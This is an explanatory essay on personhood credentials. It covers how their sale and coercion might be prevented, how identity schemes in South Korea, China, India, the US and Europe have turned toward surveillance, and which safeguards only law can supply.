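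Repeated checks also burden honest people more than they burden a puppeteer, who passes the expense on. A half-hour test every two weeks would take each member 13 hours a year. An annual fingerprint scan is much less of a burden, but it would still exclude some people.

### Making it dangerous to sell

*LinkDID* (2023), a design for digital identity, notes that anonymity and non-transferability conflict, because a service that doesn't ask who someone is can't easily notice that a credential has changed hands. LinkDID makes holders prove that they know the credential's private key. This stops a thief who has only the credential, but not a seller who also hands over the key.

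One solution is to tie the credential to something the seller would hate to lose. Durak, Marco and colleagues (2024) designed anonymous tokens that work only for someone who knows a valuable "insurance secret". If Ana's secret were the key to the digital wallet holding her savings, selling a usable token would mean giving the buyer access to them.

She could get round this by keeping the secret and having her phone answer whenever the buyer passed on a request for proof from the forum. *No Honor Among Crooks* (Kretzler and Li, 2025) addresses this with a property called betrayability: a buyer who gets such help can steal the secret without Ana noticing. Ana therefore has to trust the buyer with her savings whether she hands over the secret or only helps. Kretzler and Li prove the protocol secure and have built and tested it.

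The strength of the threat depends on how valuable the secret is. Someone with no savings has little to lose, and people short of money are the most likely to sell. An operator who sets up the credential, as Idena's puppeteers did, could tie it to an empty wallet. The design also makes delegation harder, because a company that ran Ana's assistant would be in the same position as the buyer. According to Porcelli, fitting the design to existing tokens would also need new cryptography in people's wallets.

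The law can supply a similar threat. *zk-X509* points out that sharing the private key of a Korean digital certificate is a criminal offence. It distinguishes this from a milder kind of sharing, in which the owner provides only the signatures needed for one registration, which the borrower can't reuse elsewhere. A law against renting out personhood credentials might deter casual sellers, but prosecutors would have to find them through payments or adverts, since the credential wouldn't identify anyone.

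### Biometric unlocking

A phone could require a scan of its owner's face before each use of the credential, so a buyer would need the seller present as well as the phone. This would seriously hinder a campaign with thousands of accounts that post several times a day, but a campaign with seven accounts would only need to make a few calls to a few sellers.

A face check can run on the user's phone or on a server, and both options have drawbacks. World's current check runs on the phone, according to *BioBind*. This is good for privacy, but the phone belongs to the person with an incentive to cheat. World concedes in its white paper, quoted by Ohlhaver and colleagues, that there is "no absolute assurance" that a phone is running the right code or that its camera images are genuine. As of October 2026, World also had a draft version in which a sealed program on a cloud server compares the faces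 and signs the result. This is harder to tamper with, but the program sees the raw face images, even though the credential is meant to reveal nothing.

A face check at every use would also prevent delegation, since Ana's assistant couldn't act while she was asleep. Checking only when she opens an account would allow delegation, but the buyer could still use the account afterwards.

### Holders who have no choice

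Some people hand over a credential because a partner, an employer or an official makes them. A remedy that punishes sellers also punishes these people. A woman whose husband controls her phone gains nothing from a token that puts her savings at risk.

One of Ford's requirements for proof of personhood is protection against coercion. Ford's *Personhood*, a list of talks and papers, includes TRIP, a 2025 registration method for online elections designed to provide this protection. Voters register in person, alone in a booth, where a machine prints one real credential and as many fake ones as they ask for. The fakes look identical to the real one and seem to work, but votes cast with them don't count. Voters can give a fake to someone coercing them, or sell it, and vote later with the real one.

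The method works because anyone who knows the challenge in advance can fake a Schnorr proof. The machine has to print its first number before it receives the challenge for a real credential, but it receives the challenge first for a fake. The voter sees the order of the steps, but nobody can tell it from the finished paper, so buyers can't know whether they have paid for a real credential.

This suits elections, where votes are counted later and out of sight. It would also suit the energy board's consultation, since the board could receive letters sent with fake credentials and leave them out of the total. It works badly for a forum, because a buyer would quickly notice if posts never appeared. The forum would therefore have to publish posts made with fake credentials, which would give the buyer what they paid for. TRIP also requires everyone to visit a booth, which rules out enrolling from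 home with a passport or national e-ID.

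## How proof of personhood could become surveillance

Partners and employers coerce holders one at a time, but a government can change the rules for everyone. Several governments have already made people prove who they are before they post online.

### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korea's largest websites had to confirm people's identities before letting them post. Most people verified themselves with their resident registration number, which Koreans keep for life, and could then post under a nickname. Lawmakers wanted to curb abusive comments by making their writers traceable. The rule first covered sites with at least 200,000 or 300,000 daily visitors, depending on the type of site. In 2009 the threshold fell to 100,000.

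The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found that abusive comments fell from 13.9% of the total in 2007 to 13% in 2008. Daegon Cho, Soodong Kim and Alessandro Acquisti compared posts on Korean forums before and after the rule and found less swearing overall, though the effect varied between groups of users. These comparisons could understate the rule's effect, since abuse might have grown without it, but a fall of less than one percentage point is a small benefit for a rule that identified most of the country's internet users.

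In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted identity numbers. Korean sites had already collected identity numbers before 2007, so the rule was not the only reason they held them, but it gave large sites a legal reason to keep asking for them.

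The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. It found no clear reduction in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign sites, where the rule didn't apply. In 2009 Google had switched off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube instead of checking identities, but Koreans could avoid the block by choosing another country in the settings.

If websites had used personhood credentials, they would have had no identity numbers to lose. But lawmakers would probably have rejected the credentials, because a credential that hides its holder's name can't help anyone trace an abusive comment.

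### China's national network ID

For years, Chinese platforms have had to check who their users are, usually through a phone number that the phone company has tied to an identity document. In July 2025, rules for a national network ID took effect. People enrol through a state app with an identity document, a face scan and a phone number. They receive a string of letters and digits that contains no personal details, and a matching online certificate.

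A platform that accepts the network ID learns that the state has checked the user. It doesn't need the person's name or identity number, and under the rules it may not ask for them unless the law requires it or the user agrees. For the platform, the network ID looks much like a personhood credential. The network ID also reduces the harm from a breach like South Korea's.

The state, however, keeps its ability to identify users. The system that holds people's real identities also answers the platforms' requests, so the state can see which platforms each person has joined and turn any network ID back into a name. The platforms still hold the posts, but Chinese law requires them to help the police.

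The ID is officially voluntary. When the government published the rules in May 2025, state media reported that about six million people had activated one, in a country of 1.4 billion, so most people were evidently doing without it. But someone who declines still has to give the platform a phone number or an identity document. Declining changes which organisations hold their data but doesn't make them anonymous. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared an earlier draft of the rules to installing a monitor on everyone's online activity. Her post soon disappeared from the social network Weibo.

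### Aadhaar beyond welfare

Function creep is the gradual spread of a system to purposes other than the one that justified it. India's government introduced Aadhaar as a voluntary number that would help poor people claim benefits. By 2017 the government had told people to link the number to their tax returns, bank accounts and phones, citing tax evasion, money laundering and terrorism. Some schools and exam boards also asked for the number.

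In September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one but limited its use. The government could still require it for welfare and tax. The court struck down the requirements for bank accounts and phones, along with a provision that let private companies demand the number. It also cut the time officials could keep records of Aadhaar checks from five years to six months.

The 2019 Dalberg survey found that banks and phone companies often kept insisting on Aadhaar. That year India's parliament changed the law so that they could use it with customers who volunteered it. In January 2025 the government let more private companies apply to use Aadhaar checks if their services were in the public interest.

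In *The Digital Identity Event Horizon*, New Design Congress, a research group critical of digital identity, describes a searchable national citizenship database that the US government unveiled in June 2025. Officials now use it for voter rolls, benefits and deportations.

An issuer of unlinkable credentials would have no record of their use that it could later repurpose. But the requirement to hold one could still spread from social networks to job applications and rail tickets, just as the requirement for Aadhaar spread.

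### Where the data go when US sites check ages

Since 2022, twenty-five US states have passed laws requiring sites with content "harmful to minors" to check visitors' ages. In *Papers, Please*, Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to visitors' data. In August 2025 they loaded the home pages of a million popular sites as if from Georgia and Texas, which had such laws, and from New York, which didn't. They searched for code from known age-check companies.

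The study found these companies on 1,650 sites visited from Georgia, 1,602 from Texas and 619 from New York. One company, Yoti, appeared on about 1,000 sites each in Georgia and Texas, and on 45 in New York. Its dominance comes largely from two customers. Of its 991 sites in Georgia, 701 seem to belong to one operator of adult sites and 214 to another, but Yoti handles visitors to all of them.

The researchers then took Yoti's checks apart to see what left the browser.

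- At the start of a check, the browser contacts two outside companies that look up the visitor's network address and approximate location. Both learn that someone at that address is trying to prove their age.
- The selfie check sends Yoti a photograph, along with details such as the device model, operating system version, memory and connection speed. Together with the network address, these could probably identify the device again.
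- The document check sends photographs of an ID and, if the site wants it, a selfie to compare.
- The card check sends card details to the payment company Stripe, which also received the name of the site the person wanted to visit. The person's bank saw a request from "Yoti Ltd".

Yoti has since told the Georgia Tech researchers that Stripe no longer receives the site's name, according to their summary of *Papers, Please*, but they have not confirmed this. They could observe only the browser, so they can't tell what data Yoti keeps or how it uses it.

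The checks did little to keep children out. The researchers detected a check on fewer than 15% of the sites that label themselves as adult, though some may ask for one after the home page. They also passed the selfie check by using a browser extension to swap in another picture.

The US Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-verification law in 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The majority reasoned that websites and age-check companies "have every incentive to assure users of their privacy". They may have that incentive, but they can reassure users and still collect more data than they need.

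A zero-knowledge proof of age would have made the selfie, the ID photograph and the card unnecessary. State laws differ on whether a site could rely on one. According to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), 16 states explicitly require people to submit government-issued identification, a requirement that an anonymous proof might not satisfy. Florida requires sites to offer an anonymous check by an outside company that can't keep personal data. Tennessee requires companies to keep "anonymized" records of the checks for at least seven years.

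### Proposals to tie accounts to people

In 2026 several governments moved towards similar checks on social media. Greece was considering whether to require people to verify their real identities to open or keep an account on a major platform (*Greece moves to ban social media anonymity over safety concerns*, 2026). Officials wanted to curb abuse and misinformation before the 2027 elections (The Online Citizen, *Greece advances plan to link social media accounts to real identities*, 2026). By July the government's spokesman, Pavlos Marinakis, was also presenting identification as an answer to the dangers of AI (speech covered in SBC TV's *Μαρινάκης ζητά ταυτοποίηση χρηστών στο διαδίκτυο*, 2026).

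Marinakis has said the aim is to know who is behind every pseudonym, according to Ellada24. A personhood credential is designed to make that impossible. It would address his concern about AI-run accounts but not his concern about real people who insult others under false names.

Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, proposed at Davos in January 2025 that every social media account in the EU be linked to a digital identity wallet, as reported in Biometric Update's *Link EU digital ID wallet to social media accounts to end anonymity*. People could keep their nicknames, but the authorities could identify the person behind one after a crime. The plan would make users identifiable through the same wallet that could support anonymous credentials.

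Other governments are moving towards identity checks through age limits on social media. Greece's parliament voted in October 2026 to ban under-15s from 2027, with checks through a state app called Kids Wallet (Amprazis, 2026, *Ψηφίστηκε το μπλόκο στα social media στα παιδιά κάτω των 15 ετών*). Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced a ban for under-16s in a speech in February (La Moncloa, 2026, *World Governments Summit 2026*). Buckley (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects in *Act Now to Stop California’s Paternalistic and Privacy-Destroying Social Media Ban* that a California bill with the same age limit as Spain's would force every user to verify their identity.

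In September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would propose an EU law with age limits of 13 and 15. The EU's age-verification app doesn't give sites a user's name, so Walsh (2026) overstates the problem in *The EU Kids Act is going to force identity verification* by arguing that any robust age check is an identity check. But every adult would still have to prove their age to some provider first.

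The Australian state of Victoria has proposed letting a tribunal order platforms to identify anonymous users accused of vilification, according to Stan (2026), *Victoria proposes forcing social media platforms to unmask anonymous accounts*. This is narrower than the Greek plan, which would identify everyone in advance, because it would affect one account at a time, after a complaint.

### Whether the issuer can trace use

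Supporters of personhood credentials say that unlinkability would prevent this kind of tracking. It does stop the issuer from tracing use, provided the cryptography holds and the issuer signs everyone's credentials with the same key. But the government also has to choose an unlinkable design. China's network ID hides names from platforms but hides nothing from the state, and the EU's model wallet leaves zero-knowledge proofs off. Users can't easily tell from a tick on a phone screen which kind of system produced it.

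Even a perfectly unlinkable credential protects people better when the authorities are looking for an unknown author than when they already suspect someone. Suppose a tribunal orders Ana's forum to identify the author of a post. The forum can hand over her nullifier, which is the code her credential produces for that forum, and her network address. The nullifier doesn't identify her by itself, but the address may lead to her home. If the police already suspect Ana and have her unlocked phone, they can use her secret to compute her nullifier and check whether it matches the author's. If she had joined with a throwaway email address and deleted it, they would have had less evidence linking her to the post.

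### Whether services will ask for more

A credential limits only the information it reveals, so a sign-up form can still ask for a phone number. Adler and colleagues also warn that a dishonest service could trick people into uploading an ID by pretending their credential needs renewing.

Most websites have a commercial reason to ask visitors for less personal information, because a site that demands ID could lose about three in four of them. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, tested how 1,635 adults responded to different age checks before viewing R-rated content. When they only had to tick a box, 99% completed the check, compared with 23–27% when they needed a government ID.

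The home pages that Minocha and colleagues collected suggest that sites act on this. Of the 1,650 sites that used an age-check company for visitors from Georgia, 1,054 used none for visitors from New York. In their summary, the researchers emphasise the checks they did find in New York and interpret them as a spill-over from other states' laws. This is doubtful, because the most common company there, ID.me, probably checks identities for other purposes. Only 39 sites that label themselves as adult had a check in New York, compared with about 800 in Georgia.

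Laws therefore look like a bigger threat than website operators who want to know more about their visitors, at least where visitors can easily go elsewhere. People have less choice when dealing with a bank, an employer or a social network that all their friends use.

Anonymous proofs could also make checks more common. A forum that would never ask for a passport might ask for a proof that takes a second and drives few people away. Each request would reveal very little, but people without a credential would face a barrier on many more sites. Requiring credentials on all platforms can also build up large stores of sensitive data at a few intermediaries, according to a draft on the design of age checks (IETF, 2026). Anonymous proofs would shrink these stores, but sites would still have to work out where each visitor was to know which law applied.

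### Refusal and revocation as penalties

If Ana's issuer refuses to renew her credential, she could lose access to every service that relies on it, whereas a ban from a forum would only take away one account.

Porcelli accepts that building on a national ID gives the state a power that no platform has. If the state revokes Ana's ID, she can't collect new tokens. Her existing tokens work until the epoch ends, which would be a few weeks at most with monthly epochs. This would be true even in Porcelli's ideal design, which has no separate token issuer. Georgia Tech raises the same concern about digital driving licences, whose standard must allow revocation but doesn't specify how it should work.

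Short expiry dates make it easier for a government to exclude someone, because it can refuse to renew their credential instead of cancelling it.

Governments already withhold identity documents as a penalty. US law, for example, denies a passport to a parent who owes more than $2,500 in child support. A government proposal to refuse personhood credentials to people convicted of online harassment would probably find plenty of support.

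Unlinkability stops a state issuer from telling which accounts are Ana's, so it can't punish her for an anonymous post unless it identifies her some other way. But it can still punish her for anything it knows under her real name, such as a debt, a conviction or membership of a banned party. Adler and colleagues accept that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. An independent issuer would help them only if services accepted its credentials, and the government could forbid that.

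### Buterin's case against one identity per person

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, supports zero-knowledge proofs but argues that limiting each person to one identity is dangerous even if the proofs work perfectly. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), he points out that an ordinary person can open about five Google accounts. People use spare accounts to keep a public identity apart from a private one. If each social network allowed only one account per credential, they would have to choose between the two identities and might end up with less privacy than they have now.

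The limit of one account per person also makes coercion easier. Suppose an official asks Ana to reveal her account on the forum. If she were allowed several, she could show a harmless one and keep quiet about the rest, but under the limit the official knows she has no others. With her secret, the official could also compute her code at every service and find all her accounts. Buterin notes that the United States already makes some visa applicants disclose their social media accounts, and that employers could do the same.

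One technical defence is to have Ana and the service compute the code together, so that she couldn't prove which account was hers without the service's help. Buterin thinks this would make coercion harder but not impossible.

A fixed limit of five identities wouldn't solve the problem, in his view, because a coercer who knows the limit can demand all five. People also need spare identities because pseudonyms are easy to trace to a person. Picking one person out of everyone alive takes only about 33 bits of information, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. AI tools can collect those bits from someone's word choice, topics and posting times.

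Buterin would instead let people have many identities but make each extra one more expensive, so that N identities cost N² times as much as one. If one identity cost $1, three would cost $9 and 1,000 would cost $1 million. The reasoning comes from voting, where someone with ten times as much at stake can buy ten times as many votes, each worth ten times as much to them, for a total gain 100 times as large. A price that rises with the square of the number of votes cancels this advantage.

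The price rises only for a buyer whom the system recognises as one person, so a campaigner who recruits 1,000 people to buy one identity each would pay $1,000 plus the recruits' fees. A strict limit of one identity per person has the same weakness, so Buterin's scheme would hinder large campaigns about as much while letting honest people hold more than one identity.

Nobody has to enforce the formula exactly. Buterin thinks a world with many kinds of ID comes close to it, because most people can get one or two easily but find each additional one harder to get. A coercer couldn't know how many IDs Ana had. This protection would fail if one kind of ID became almost universal and services accepted nothing else.

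### How supporters reply

Adler and colleagues proposed a system with several issuers in 2024 that is close to what Buterin wants. The two proposals differ mainly over whether there should be a known maximum number of credentials per person. A known maximum lets a forum estimate how many accounts a campaigner could control, but it also lets a coercer work out how many accounts a victim could have.

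Services could remove much of Buterin's objection by using a counter to allow each credential two or three unlinkable accounts, though a campaign would then need fewer people to run the same number of accounts. Allowing several accounts seems worth that drawback on social networks, but it would make no sense for a public consultation, where each person should count once. Adler and colleagues leave open whether the law should give people a right to several verified pseudonyms.

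Civil-liberties groups also worry about people who have no credential or don't trust it. Adler and colleagues agree that people may speak less freely if they merely believe a credential links their posts to their name. They add that readers may dismiss anyone who posts without one. They propose keeping credentials optional and using them for extra features rather than basic access.

The reply that use is optional is the weakest of these, judging by Aadhaar at Indian banks and China's network ID. The EU age app and PACT could also stop being optional in practice. Use stays optional only if someone has a duty to keep an alternative working.

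### What mathematics can prevent and what only law can

| Threat | What cryptography can do | What the law would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer tracks where people use credentials | Prevent it, in an unlinkable design | Require such a design and forbid a less private replacement |
| A court or the police look for an account's owner | Keep the name out of the service's records | Limit access to network addresses and other records |
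| An official or employer forces someone to reveal an account | Make it harder, if the service helps to compute the code | Ban such demands |
| A service also asks for a name or phone number | Nothing | Ban requests for data that the service doesn't need |
| The issuer refuses or cancels a credential | Hide the holder's anonymous posts from the issuer | Give people a right to a credential, with reasons and an appeal |
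| Services shut out people without a credential | Nothing | Guarantee another way in |

The EU has written two of these protections into its wallet law. Services may not disadvantage people who don't use a wallet, and must keep other means of access available. They also may not refuse a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires them to identify the user. Under that exception, if Greece passed a real-name law for social media, platforms there might no longer have to accept pseudonyms, though Greece would first have to show that its law was compatible with the rest of EU law.

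A rule about personal data also needs penalties. Most US age-check laws require companies to delete personal information after the check, but Virginia's doesn't. In South Dakota, keeping or selling the information is a crime, and a repeat offence is a felony. Users and most regulators can't see inside a company's servers, so auditors would have to check that the company had deleted the data.

Adler and colleagues suggest that where the law already stops a service from demanding government ID, it could also stop the service from demanding a government-issued personhood credential. This would prevent a state from using anonymous credentials to set up checkpoints where it couldn't require passports. It would also rule out some useful defences against bots, so lawmakers would need to allow exceptions for things like public consultations.

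Courts can remove a bad rule, but they work slowly. South Korea's real-name rule lasted five years, and hackers stole the details of 35 million users in the fourth year. A separate rule, which made people confirm their names before posting about elections on news sites during campaigns, stayed in force until the Constitutional Court struck it down in January 2021.
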